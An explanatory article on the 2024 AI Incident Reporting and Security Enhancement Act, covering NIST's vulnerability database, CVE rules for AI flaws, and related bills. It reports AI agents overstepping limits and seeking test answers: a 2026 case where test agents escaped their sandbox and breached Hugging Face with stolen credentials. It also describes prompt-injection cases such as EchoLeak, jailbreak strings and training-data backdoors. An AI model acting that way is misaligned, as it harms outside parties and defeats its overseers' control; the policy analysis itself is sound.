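# The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9720, 2024)

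## What the bill is and where it came from

The *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (H.R. 9720) was a short bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. It would have added the security weaknesses of AI systems to the government's database of software weaknesses and started a study of whether and how people should voluntarily report AI incidents. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced it on 20 September 2024 with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. A House committee approved it five days later, but the full House never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

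The bill would have given both jobs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and a clause near the end of the bill rules out any new enforcement authority. NIST does maintain the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a public database of known security weaknesses in software and hardware. On incidents, NIST would have had to consult the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect government networks and critical infrastructure. CISA also sponsors the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), which gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier. The NVD builds on the CVE list, so a change to one tends to involve the other.

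### Vulnerabilities, incidents and flaws

H.R. 9720 defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness in an AI system, or in its security procedures, internal controls or implementation, that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger. A threat source can be an attacker with an intent and a method, or a situation that accidentally triggers the weakness.

If a shop's chatbot will read out other customers' addresses when someone pastes in a particular string of text, that bug is a vulnerability. An incident occurs when somebody pastes in the string and copies the addresses. H.R. 9720 refers to "security" incidents, like this one, and "safety" incidents, but it leaves both terms for NIST and the people NIST would convene to define. When the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) proposed its own reporting system, it noted that there was no universally agreed definition of an AI safety incident,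 so it used definitions from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

"Flaw" is a later and broader term from the successor bill that Ross introduced in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines an AI flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. The definition doesn't require intent to harm or actual harm, so a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a painkiller has a flaw even if nobody attacked it and nobody has yet been hurt.

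### How an ordinary vulnerability gets into the NVD

The bill assumes the existing system for handling software vulnerabilities, so it helps to follow one conventional bug through that system. Log4j is a free software library that many Java programs use to write their logs. In 2021 it turned out to have a very serious vulnerability, now identified as CVE-2021-44228. The steps described here are those a similar bug would go through under current rules.

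Someone finds the bug and asks for an identifier. MITRE, the non-profit corporation that maintains the CVE programme, can assign one, and so can the many software companies, open-source foundations, researchers and others that the programme has authorised as "CVE Numbering Authorities". The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first opportunity to the authority whose scope fits best, which is often the product's supplier. For Log4j, that is the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains it. If the vulnerability is already public and the authority declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide for itself whether the vulnerability is real and, if it is, direct another authority to assign the identifier.

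The authority then decides how many vulnerabilities there are, if any. The CVE definition covers weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability (keeping data secret, keeping it correct and keeping the system running), and conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of a security policy. The 2026 definition of a flaw is very close to the second part, but widens the policy from security to safety and other bad effects. Bugs that a developer could fix independently of each other generally get separate identifiers. A bug in shared code gets only one, however many products contain the code, which matters a great deal for a library like Log4j. In doubtful cases, the rules favour assigning an identifier. They also forbid an authority to decide solely on the type of technology, and give AI and machine learning as examples.

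This step mainly gives the vulnerability a shared name. Without one, two companies discussing a flaw in a logging library can't be sure they mean the same flaw. The authority also writes a short record, which must identify at least one product as affected or possibly affected and give the vulnerability's type or cause. It must publish the record within 72 hours of making the identifier public, and preferably within 24.

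The record usually shows up in the NVD within an hour. The next stage is enrichment, in which NVD analysts add the information that makes the entry useful to a machine or a busy security team. NIST, in *CVEs and the NVD Process*, describes the work as follows:

- Analysts read the references that came with the record, label them, and search the internet for anything else that is public and relevant.
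- They assign a code for the kind of weakness, such as improper checking of input.
- They give a severity score, on a standard scale from 0 to 10, if the record does not already have one. (Log4j's hole scored 10.)
- They write a machine-readable statement of which products and versions the vulnerability affects.
- A second experienced analyst checks the result before it goes out.

The statement of affected versions lets scanning tools identify vulnerable software automatically. The security vendor Minimus uses the Log4j entry as its example in *What NIST's NVD Changes Mean for Vulnerability Management*. One of the entry's statements covers versions from 2.0.1 up to, but not including, 2.3.1. If a company's software inventory lists Log4j 2.3.0, a scanning tool can match the two and flag the problem. The security team can then use the severity score to decide whether to fix it tonight or next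 month.

The NVD does no testing of its own and relies on what suppliers and researchers have made public (NIST, *General Information*, 2022). Since April 2026, NIST has enriched only the CVEs it considers a priority, because it could not clear its backlog (NIST, 2026). Still, Congresswoman Deborah Ross's office fairly described the NVD as an authoritative dataset that organisations across the world use (*Passed out of House Science Committee*). If AI vulnerabilities had proper entries there, security teams could receive warnings about them through tools they already run.

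### The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act

An earlier Senate bill had already proposed using the CVE programme and the NVD for AI. Senators Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 4230) on 1 May 2024. Warner's office explained in *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (2024) that the two did not reflect how far AI systems can differ from traditional software, and that attacks on AI often do not look like conventional hacking.

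In a one-page summary, *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, Senators Warner and Tillis (2024) argued that a list of vulnerabilities lets an organisation fix them before anyone exploits them, while a record of incidents and near misses lets it spot trends and prevent repeats. Their model was aviation, where incident reporting has helped build a culture of safety.

S. 4230 set deadlines for nearly all its requirements. Within 180 days of enactment, NIST would have had to begin updating the NVD's procedures to include AI security vulnerabilities "to the greatest extent practicable", and to identify the characteristics that make some of them unsuitable for the NVD and develop other procedures for those. CISA would have had to do the same for the CVE programme by the same deadline. NIST would also have had 30 days to start reviewing whether the existing voluntary standards for reporting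 vulnerabilities work for AI.

The bill would have required NIST and CISA to set up a public database of AI security and safety incidents within a year. Companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics could have confidentially reported confirmed or suspected incidents. NIST would have decided which incidents posed a material risk and belonged in the database, giving priority to those involving critical infrastructure, potentially catastrophic effects, or widely used products. Published descriptions would have left out the names of those affected unless they agreed to be named.

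The bill defined the incidents this database would cover broadly. A safety incident was any event that increased the risk that an AI system would cause physical or psychological harm, or endanger life, health, property or the environment. No harm had to follow, so near misses counted. A security incident included an event that made it easier for a third party to extract information about how an AI system behaves. Read literally, that could cover a fair amount of ordinary research, since outside researchers probe models to see how they behave. NIST would have had to rely mostly on its own judgement of what was material to filter incidents.

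The third major provision would have created an AI Security Center within 90 days at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The center would have written guidance on "counter-AI" techniques, which extract information about an AI system or manipulate it in order to subvert that system or a neighbouring one. It would also have run a subsidised test-bed where outside researchers could study companies' proprietary models, if the companies agreed. A smaller provision would have had CISA organise work on supply-chain risks in training AI, such as poorly documented data and reliance on remote workers to label it.

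IBM, the trade association ITI and the advocacy group Center for AI Policy backed the Senate bill. IBM also asked Congress to adequately fund the tracking systems, for which the bill provided no money.

### What H.R. 9720 kept and what it dropped

The House companion of S. 4230 is H.R. 9737, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, although some press coverage pairs S. 4230 with H.R. 9720. A companion is a bill with the same or nearly the same text in the other chamber, and H.R. 9737 has the Senate bill's title, structure and, for long stretches, exact words. Ross and Beyer also introduced it on 20 September 2024, the same day as H.R. 9720. Congresswoman Deborah Ross's office presented it as the House half of the Warner and Tillis effort in *Ross, Beyer Introduce Legislation to Regulate Artificial Intelligence Security, Mitigate Risk Incidents*.

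H.R. 9737's only substantial addition was protection for people who report incidents. It would have barred employers from punishing current or former employees or contractors for reporting through the new system or to Congress, and from requiring them to ask permission first. Someone who suffered retaliation could have complained to the Secretary of Labor, and gone to federal court if no final decision came within 180 days.

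H.R. 9720 resembles a reduced version of these two bills. It reuses some of their phrases, including "greatest extent practicable", but requires much less.

| | S. 4230 and H.R. 9737 | H.R. 9720 |
|---|---|---|
| AI vulnerabilities in the NVD | NIST begins the update within 180 days | NIST begins an update, with no deadline and only if funds are available |
| AI vulnerabilities in the CVE programme | CISA begins the update within 180 days | No provision |
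| AI incidents | Public database of voluntary reports within one year | NIST convenes a process to consider voluntary tracking, and reports to Congress within three years |
| Meaning of "incident" | Defined in the bill | Left to the process |
| NSA AI Security Center | Required within 90 days | No provision |
| Protection for people who report | H.R. 9737 only | No provision |

The biggest change from the Secure AI Act is in incident reporting. That bill would have had the government collecting reports within a year. H.R. 9720 instead required NIST to assess, among other things, whether tracking incidents would be useful and cost-effective, so the government could have spent three years studying the matter and then advised Congress against collecting any reports. The bill also limited this work to "substantial" incidents.

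H.R. 9720 is broader than the Secure AI Act in one respect, because it also covers weaknesses that a situation might trigger by accident. The Secure AI Act counts a weakness as an AI security vulnerability only if a third party could exploit it to subvert the system.

The cuts probably helped H.R. 9720 advance. H.R. 9737 gave duties to CISA and the NSA and created employment rights, and it went to four House committees: Science, Homeland Security, Intelligence, and Education and the Workforce. H.R. 9720 gave duties only to NIST and went to the Science Committee alone. It also had a Republican sponsor, Obernolte, who chaired the House's AI working group (Axios, *House Science advances two AI bills*, 2024), while both of H.R. 9737's House sponsors were Democrats.

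### What became of the Secure AI Act

Neither version got a committee vote, and both expired when that Congress ended. LegiScan's *US HB9737* (2024) lists the Senate bill's last action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee. CongressDocket's *Secure A.I. Act of 2024* lists no action on the House version after 20 September 2024, the day it was introduced.

The NSA centre did become law, but through the annual defence act of December 2024. The act gave a statutory basis to a centre that the agency had set up in September 2023, as Federal News Network explained in *Here are the key tech workforce provisions* (2024). An early version of the provision, which the legislation tracker AGORA lists as *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, Title V, Section 505* (2024), included the research test-bed. The final version, listed as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 6504*, leaves the test-bed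 out. It keeps the centre's work on guidance and secure adoption, and allows the NSA's director to close the centre after three years if the director gives Congress the reasons.

On 21 July 2026, Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate. It revives the public incident database and the NVD and CVE duties, with tighter definitions. An event now has to "materially" increase a risk, extracting information about a model counts only if it is unauthorised, and the definition of a safety incident no longer includes psychological harm. The bill would also go well beyond voluntary reporting by requiring companies to give the NSA access to frontier models, including their weights, at least 21 days before release, with fines starting at $100,000 a day. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, shows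 no co-sponsors and no action since the bill was introduced.

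## How the bill would bring AI vulnerabilities into the National Vulnerability Database

Press coverage of H.R. 9720 usually described it as adding AI to the NVD. Lawinski (2024), in *Congress Advances Bill to Add AI to National Vulnerability Database*, wrote that it would give NIST a mandate to incorporate AI systems, and CyberScoop's *House panel moves bill that adds AI systems to National Vulnerability Database* (2024) put the same idea in its headline. Section 2(a), the part that deals with vulnerabilities, is weaker than that. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives NIST three tasks, to carry out with industry, standards bodies and other federal agencies:

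1. Settle common definitions, and identify any characteristics of AI security vulnerabilities that make the NVD "inappropriate" for managing them. NIST would then develop other procedures for the vulnerabilities that have those characteristics.
2. Support the development of standards and guidance for managing technical vulnerabilities in AI.
3. "Initiate a process" to update NIST's procedures for the NVD, so that the database and the work around it incorporate AI security vulnerabilities "to the greatest extent practicable".

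The headlines describe the third task, which has to be consistent with the other two. NIST would therefore work out which AI vulnerabilities don't belong in the NVD before changing the database to take the rest. If it decided that most don't belong, it could comply with the bill and add very little. That isn't necessarily a fault. A database organised around products and versions may be a bad home for some AI problems, and the first task would at least oblige NIST to find another way of handling them. (The 2026 successor bill supports a national database for AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.)

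Section 2(a) has no deadline. The bill would have required NIST to report to Congress on incident reporting within three years, but not on the NVD work. NIST would have had to initiate a process, and a first meeting might have been enough to meet that requirement. All three tasks are also "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the bill doesn't authorise a specific sum. If Congress had provided no money, NIST could have left them undone.

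NIST also controls only part of the system. Vulnerabilities reach the NVD through the CVE list, and H.R. 9720 gave the CVE programme no duties. NIST could have improved how its analysts describe AI vulnerabilities in the NVD, but it couldn't have required a numbering authority to issue a CVE identifier for one.

Many AI vulnerabilities were already receiving CVE identifiers. The rule against refusing an identifier solely because of the type of technology took effect in August 2024, the month before Ross introduced the bill. Presenters at a workshop that October summarized the change as "Open season on cloud! And AI!" (CVE Program, *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024*, 2024). *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 and classed 1.57% of them, roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. About two thirds of those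 were conventional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and the rest, 0.52% of all the CVEs sorted, involved attacks on the AI itself.

### What counts as an AI security vulnerability

The bill defines an AI security vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger, and a threat source as anything that could do so, on purpose or by accident.

Each of these two definitions relies on the other, so their meaning depends mostly on the word "weakness", which the bill doesn't define.

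The bill's definition of a vulnerability is broader than the one that governs the CVE list. If a bank lets every employee rewrite the instructions of its customer chatbot, that is a weakness in internal controls, which the bill expressly covers. But a CVE record has to name an affected product, and in this case there isn't one. The bill's definition, read literally, also covers weaknesses triggered by accident, such as a hospital AI system that miscalculates doses whenever a nurse enters a patient's weight in pounds. The CVE Program tells its numbering authorities not to count behaviour that has no security impact, so the hospital's problem would probably not get an identifier. NIST would have had to record such cases outside the CVE list or apply the definition more narrowly in practice.

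### EchoLeak, a case that mostly fits

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Attackers could exploit it through prompt injection, planting malicious instructions in text that the model would read. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes a pattern already seen in a dozen products, in which the model follows the planted instructions, looks up private data and puts it in a link to the attacker's server. EchoLeak stood out because the victim didn't have to do anything.

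The research group Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft, a numbering authority for its own products, reserved CVE-2025-32711 in April and published the record on 11 June, after it had fixed the problem. Customers did not need to install anything, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

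The existing system handled this AI-specific flaw in Copilot without any new law. The flaw had a named product, a responsible supplier and a clear security impact. But the entry gives little detail. The copy at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, has only a dash for the version number, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers don't choose a version. The record also has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. A scanning tool using this record could tell a company only that it uses Copilot, which is probably not new information to the company.

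A flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code, also allowed an attacker to use prompt injection to extract private material. But customers can run GitLab themselves, and the record at GCVE gives exact ranges of affected versions, such as from 17.8 up to but not including 17.8.2. A security team can check those ranges against its inventory just as it would for Log4j. An entry's usefulness therefore depends mostly on whether the customer has a version to check, and much less on whether the flaw involves AI.

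NIST could address two other oddities in EchoLeak's entry. Microsoft filed the flaw under a general code for injection attacks instead of the specific code for prompt injection, so anyone searching by the specific code would miss one of the best-known examples. Microsoft also rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while NIST rated it 7.5, because Microsoft judged that the attack could reach beyond the vulnerable component and alter some data, and NIST judged that it could do neither. Guidance on scoring AI flaws would fit under the second task in section 2(a).

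### A weakness with no version, patch or owner

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "universal flaw" for a flaw that can affect many AI systems. One example would be a string of odd characters that makes chatbots from several companies answer questions they would normally refuse.

A string that makes a chatbot answer requests it would normally refuse may not count as a vulnerability. The CVE rules of August 2024 advise against counting ways around a detection system as vulnerabilities, unless the product explicitly claims to detect that particular pattern. A developer could reasonably argue that the string only gets around the chatbot's filters, and that no data leaks and nothing stops working if the chatbot then produces instructions for making a poison. A researcher could also reasonably reply that refusing such requests is an implicit security policy, and that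 the string violates it.

If a string that works against ten companies' chatbots does count as a vulnerability, somebody has to decide whether it counts as one or several. Products that don't share the vulnerable code should generally get separate identifiers. The ten chatbots probably have little code in common, so the string might need ten identifiers, and more as the companies release new models.

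Someone would also have to write a record for each vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. Developers told them that a model reaches users through many routes. Anthropic's Claude, for example, has several families, versions and modes, and people use it on a website, through a programming interface or inside other companies' products. To fix a problem, a developer needs to know the model, the version, the route and the user's location. Most of the forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to an open text box. The organisations that receive reports don't share them by default, so anyone who finds a flaw that affects many developers' models has to notify each developer separately.

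Finally, Keller expects in *No CVE, no problem?* that suppliers will never patch some AI weaknesses, so organisations will have to limit what the AI is allowed to do or watch for abuse. An NVD entry is most useful when it lists a version to upgrade to, and for these weaknesses there would be no such version.

### Which AI weaknesses qualify

The CVE programme set up an AI working group in August 2024 and spent much of 2025 trying to distinguish between these two kinds of case. In early January 2025 the group was still working out the programme's position, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). It also asked its members which specific cases should get identifiers. Later that month, the CVE Board heard that the answers were "surprisingly mixed".

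In February the group published its early thinking. As Keller, of the security company Zafran, summarises it, a prompt injection generally shouldn't get an identifier if it only gets past a detector, but can if it leads to a familiar security failure, such as exposing personal data. EchoLeak clearly falls into the second category. By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release products containing AI. The group told the CVE Board that most problems arise in the applications built on models, not in the models themselves, and the discussion turned to the need for more precise guidance on what a vulnerability is.

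NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further and argues that models should almost never get CVEs. NVIDIA sells AI hardware and software, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument is serious. If an application passes an attacker's query straight to a database, the fault is in the application, because the database is working as designed. NVIDIA likewise places the fault in the application when a model leaks some of its training data or is manipulated by a cleverly worded prompt. Any model that people can query without limits is open to such attacks, so a CVE for one model would only describe a weakness that every other model shares.

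AI companies want to hear about some of these weaknesses. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure and bug bounty policies, examined how vendors treat data poisoning, attempts to copy a model, and attempts to infer what was in its training data. More than 80% of the policies that mentioned these attacks accepted reports of them. This doesn't really contradict NVIDIA's view, because a vendor's policy only has to cover what the vendor wants to know, while a CVE is meant to help other people act. But it suggests that the CVE list would never include some useful information about models if it followed NVIDIA's view.

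Poisoned models are the hardest case. An attacker who tampers with training data can plant a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when it sees a secret trigger. NVIDIA accepts that this might deserve a CVE, because people can identify and avoid the particular file. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* places model poisoning outside the scope of the CVE programme. Under the August 2024 rules, a product that someone has modified to make it malicious "may" count. NVIDIA's position seems stronger, since a shared identifier is useful for warning people not to use a specific file.

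The vocabulary is still unsettled as well. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, from April 2026, lists just four types of weakness:

- poor handling of inputs that someone has subtly altered to fool a recognition system
- failure to check what a generative model produces
- failure to separate instructions from untrusted text in a prompt
- insecure settings for running a model

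MITRE says it is "still difficult" to tell common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit, and that many reported AI vulnerabilities turn out to be ordinary software weaknesses. The bill would have required NIST to start by settling common definitions, which specialists had already been debating for some time.

### The backlog

Even with good definitions, someone would have to analyse the entries, and NIST was already falling behind when Ross introduced the bill. In February 2024 it temporarily stopped analysing new vulnerabilities. According to CyberScoop, Tanya Brewer, who managed the NVD, blamed budget cuts, flat staffing and a steep rise in email about the database. The bill provided no funding, but when the committee considered it, Ross acknowledged "significant funding and scaling challenges" and said that she and her colleagues were looking for ways to get NIST the money.

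NIST has since fallen further behind, although it has worked faster. It enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. NIST marked some entries as deferred in April 2025. In April 2026, it limited its work to priority entries and moved every unenriched entry from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

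NIST now prioritizes three groups of vulnerabilities: those CISA knows attackers have exploited, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software a 2021 executive order defines as critical. Users can request other entries by email. None of the groups is specific to AI. A flaw in Copilot might qualify through government use, but one in a small company's chatbot probably wouldn't until someone had exploited it. NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority has given one, so if EchoLeak appeared today, its entry would normally have only Microsoft's score of 9.3.

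AI is also adding to the load by finding vulnerabilities in all kinds of software. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, some participants described a tenfold or greater increase in reports. Many of the reports were duplicates or wrong. Others were real but concerned abandoned projects, where it was unclear who should assign an identifier. One speaker cautioned that finding more vulnerabilities doesn't lead directly to more CVEs, because people still have to check them. Even so, H.R. 9720 would have added work to a part of NIST that is now turning work away.

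### What three people could do

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) estimated that the whole bill would cost $3 million from 2025 to 2029, with less than $500,000 of that in 2025. The office expected NIST to need three employees at an average of $250,000 each in 2025. That comes to $750,000 a year, or $3.75 million over five years before inflation, so the lower estimates suggest that the office expected a gradual start.

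Three people could do most of what section 2(a) literally requires. They could convene experts, draft definitions, list the kinds of AI weakness that don't suit the NVD, and write guidance on codes and scores. But they would have had to run the incident reporting process at the same time, and that alone could occupy a small team.

Infosecurity Magazine gives a total of 48,171 CVEs for 2025. If Maugeri's share of 1.57% held for that year, about 750 of them were relevant to AI, or 15 a week. Three full-time analysts might be able to enrich that many entries if they did nothing else, but the true number is probably higher, because disclosures of attacks on AI itself increased from 2024. The budget estimate includes no staff for this work, so new AI entries would have joined the same queue as all other entries.

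## How the bill would approach voluntary reporting of AI incidents

Section 2(b) of H.R. 9720 would have given NIST a second job alongside the database work. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, NIST would consult CISA and "convene a multi-stakeholder process to consider the development of a process" for voluntarily collecting, reporting and tracking substantial AI incidents. The first "process" is a series of meetings. The second is a reporting system, and NIST only had to consider developing one. Nobody could have reported an incident to NIST under the bill, because it didn't create anywhere to send a report. (The 2026 successor bill would have NIST run a reporting programme.)

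NIST would have had to invite companies, academics, nonprofits, standards bodies, civil society groups and federal agencies to take part. The federal agencies include the Sector Risk Management Agencies, each of which oversees part of the country's critical infrastructure. The Department of Energy, for example, covers the power grid. NIST could have chosen which representatives were "appropriate". The bill has no rule for what happens if the participants disagree.

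### The five tasks and the report

The people NIST convened would have had five tasks:

1. Establish common definitions of substantial AI security and safety incidents. These "may" include a way to tell the two apart and a taxonomy that sorts incidents by their characteristics or effects.
2. Assess whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth its cost.
3. Identify and provide guidelines and methods for tracking and reporting incidents across different sectors and uses.
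4. Support the development of standard reporting formats, including automated ones, that would help provide information, some of it to the public.
5. Support the development of norms for reporting, including when it is appropriate to disclose an incident publicly.

The second task is to decide whether to track incidents at all, and the third, fourth and fifth prepare for tracking them. The bill doesn't set an order, but the first task would have to come early because the cost of tracking depends on which incidents count as "substantial". A small office could handle the reports if the term covered only incidents in which somebody died, but there could be thousands if it included every chatbot that gives out a customer's address.

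The fourth task is probably the most practical. Even if the government never collected any reports, a standard format could include fields that Longpre and colleagues found missing from most existing forms, such as the model's version.

NIST would have had three years from enactment to send Congress the group's findings, with recommendations on how organisations could "voluntarily share standardized information" about incidents. The bill doesn't address whether reporting should be mandatory. It doesn't require an interim report, so if it had become law at the end of 2024, Congress might not have received any findings until the end of 2027. Like the database work, all of this depended on Congress funding it.

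### No duties and no protections

Section 2(c) rules out new enforcement authority, so NIST couldn't have fined a company for not reporting an incident or demanded its records. The clause would have changed little in practice, since the bill put no duty on anyone outside government, but it would have reassured companies that a study of voluntary reporting wasn't the first step towards NIST regulating them.

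The bill also does not protect employees who report incidents, promise confidentiality, or limit the use of reports in lawsuits. Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential business information, but a company's lawyers would probably want stronger protection before letting it tell NIST about an incident such as a chatbot leaking medical records.

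None of the group's five tasks mentions protections, though the group could have recommended them. Protections matter most once somebody is collecting reports, but without them companies might have been reluctant to discuss their own past incidents in the meetings.

The other gap is that the bill does not define "incident" or "substantial". Congresswoman Deborah Ross's office interpreted "incident" as "harm" in its press release. That reading, which the bill does not require, would exclude near misses.

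### Posey's objections

Bill Posey, a Florida Republican on the House Science Committee, supported the bill but wanted more work on it. According to CyberScoop, Posey objected to undefined terms such as "substantial artificial intelligence security incident" and argued that elected officials should set the limits of an agency's authority, particularly "post-Chevron".

Under Chevron deference, when Congress left a gap or an unclear phrase in a statute, courts accepted the responsible agency's interpretation as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice on 28 June 2024, after about 40 years, in cases that fishing groups had brought against a federal fisheries rule (Dewey and Jenks, 2024, *Loper Bright Relentless Summary*). Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear statute means. An agency that relies on vague wording is therefore more likely to lose in court, which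 gives Congress a reason to write more precisely.

This argument has little legal force against H.R. 9720. The Supreme Court's opinion, as quoted by the Cato Institute, accepts that some statutes "expressly delegate" to an agency the power to define a term. H.R. 9720 comes close to doing so, because it tells NIST to convene people to establish the definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* adds that courts will still review an agency's use of delegated policy discretion under a deferential standard. A lawsuit over the definitions also seems unlikely, because they wouldn't oblige anyone to do anything.

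The political point is stronger, because lawmakers tend to reuse definitions. California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident" in their AI laws. If NIST's group had settled on a definition, legislators might well have copied it into later laws that carry penalties, even though no elected official would have voted on the wording when it was first written.

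Posey also wanted to keep standards organisations from China and other adversarial countries out of the meetings. The bill doesn't restrict participants by nationality, but NIST could have left out anyone it didn't consider appropriate. A strict ban might have been awkward, since the main international standards bodies have Chinese members. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of HR 9671, HR 9710, HR 9720* lists amendments to other bills but none to H.R. 9720, so Posey's concerns didn't change the text.

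The argument for leaving definitions to NIST is based on the agency's experience. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the committee, pointed to NIST's "crucial role" in developing standards and tests for cybersecurity and AI (Lucas, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*). SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, liked the plan to study reporting with industry and standards bodies. Events in 2026 provided a better argument for NIST's role than Lucas or SIIA had made.

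### An example from July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to an environment without direct internet access.

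The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, then broke into it using stolen credentials and more previously unknown flaws.

The attack ran from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had told law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were behind the breach (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*) and told the public the next day.

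Hugging Face called this a security incident, and it clearly was one in the ordinary sense, since an intruder stole credentials and read private data. Whether it was an *AI* security incident depends on the definition. It might not qualify if the term covers only attacks on AI systems, because the agents got in through ordinary code that processes datasets. It also might not qualify if the term requires malice, since The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed "there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

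It was also a safety incident, because an AI system harmed an outsider by doing something its developer hadn't asked for. OpenAI later concluded in a technical report that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, meaning that the models weren't pursuing what OpenAI intended, as of security (CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*). A taxonomy that allowed only one heading per incident would therefore record this one as a security incident or a safety incident, but not both. It is just as uncertain whether the incident would count as "substantial", because the known damage was limited but OpenAI called the event unprecedented.

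Several parties could have reported the incident. Hugging Face knew what the intruder had done but not who it was. OpenAI had the agents' records. JFrog, which makes the package service, could have described the flaw in its product. The agents had also got into accounts on four other online services. A shared reporting channel might have brought this information together before 20 July.

H.R. 9720 would not have required any of them to report. If the bill had become law at the end of 2024, NIST's group would have been about halfway to its deadline and could have used the case to test its draft definitions.

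California's mandatory reporting law, SB 53, didn't require a report of the hack either. The law, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. A senior official there told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four categories of incident require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies only when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

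Legislators had written that definition themselves, as Posey would have wanted, and it did not cover the best-known AI incident of its first year. Arnold and Llerena conclude that agencies need the power to adjust what companies must report as the agencies learn more. That supports letting specialists write the definitions, as H.R. 9720 would, but not taking three years to do it.

### Two bills that would require reports

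Two House bills from the summer of 2026 would make reporting mandatory. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, on 25 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Jay Obernolte, who had co-sponsored H.R. 9720, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement.

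| | H.R. 9720 (2024) | H.R. 9477 (Moran) | H.R. 9925 (Obernolte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Nobody | Developers of models that the Commerce Department designates as significant risks | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Main triggers | None | A model tries to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access; theft of model weights; dangerous capabilities; some near misses | Unauthorised access to model weights; loss of control; some deception of the developer; mass harm |
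| Deadline | None | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or under way | 72 hours, plus 24 hours to tell police if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | None | $2 million per violation, per day | $1 million per violation, per day |

Moran's bill covers more than its title suggests. Developers would have to report a model that could materially help someone attack critical infrastructure or build a biological weapon, even if no incident had occurred. They would also have to report serious incidents that they avoided only by luck. The Commerce Department could investigate and issue subpoenas.

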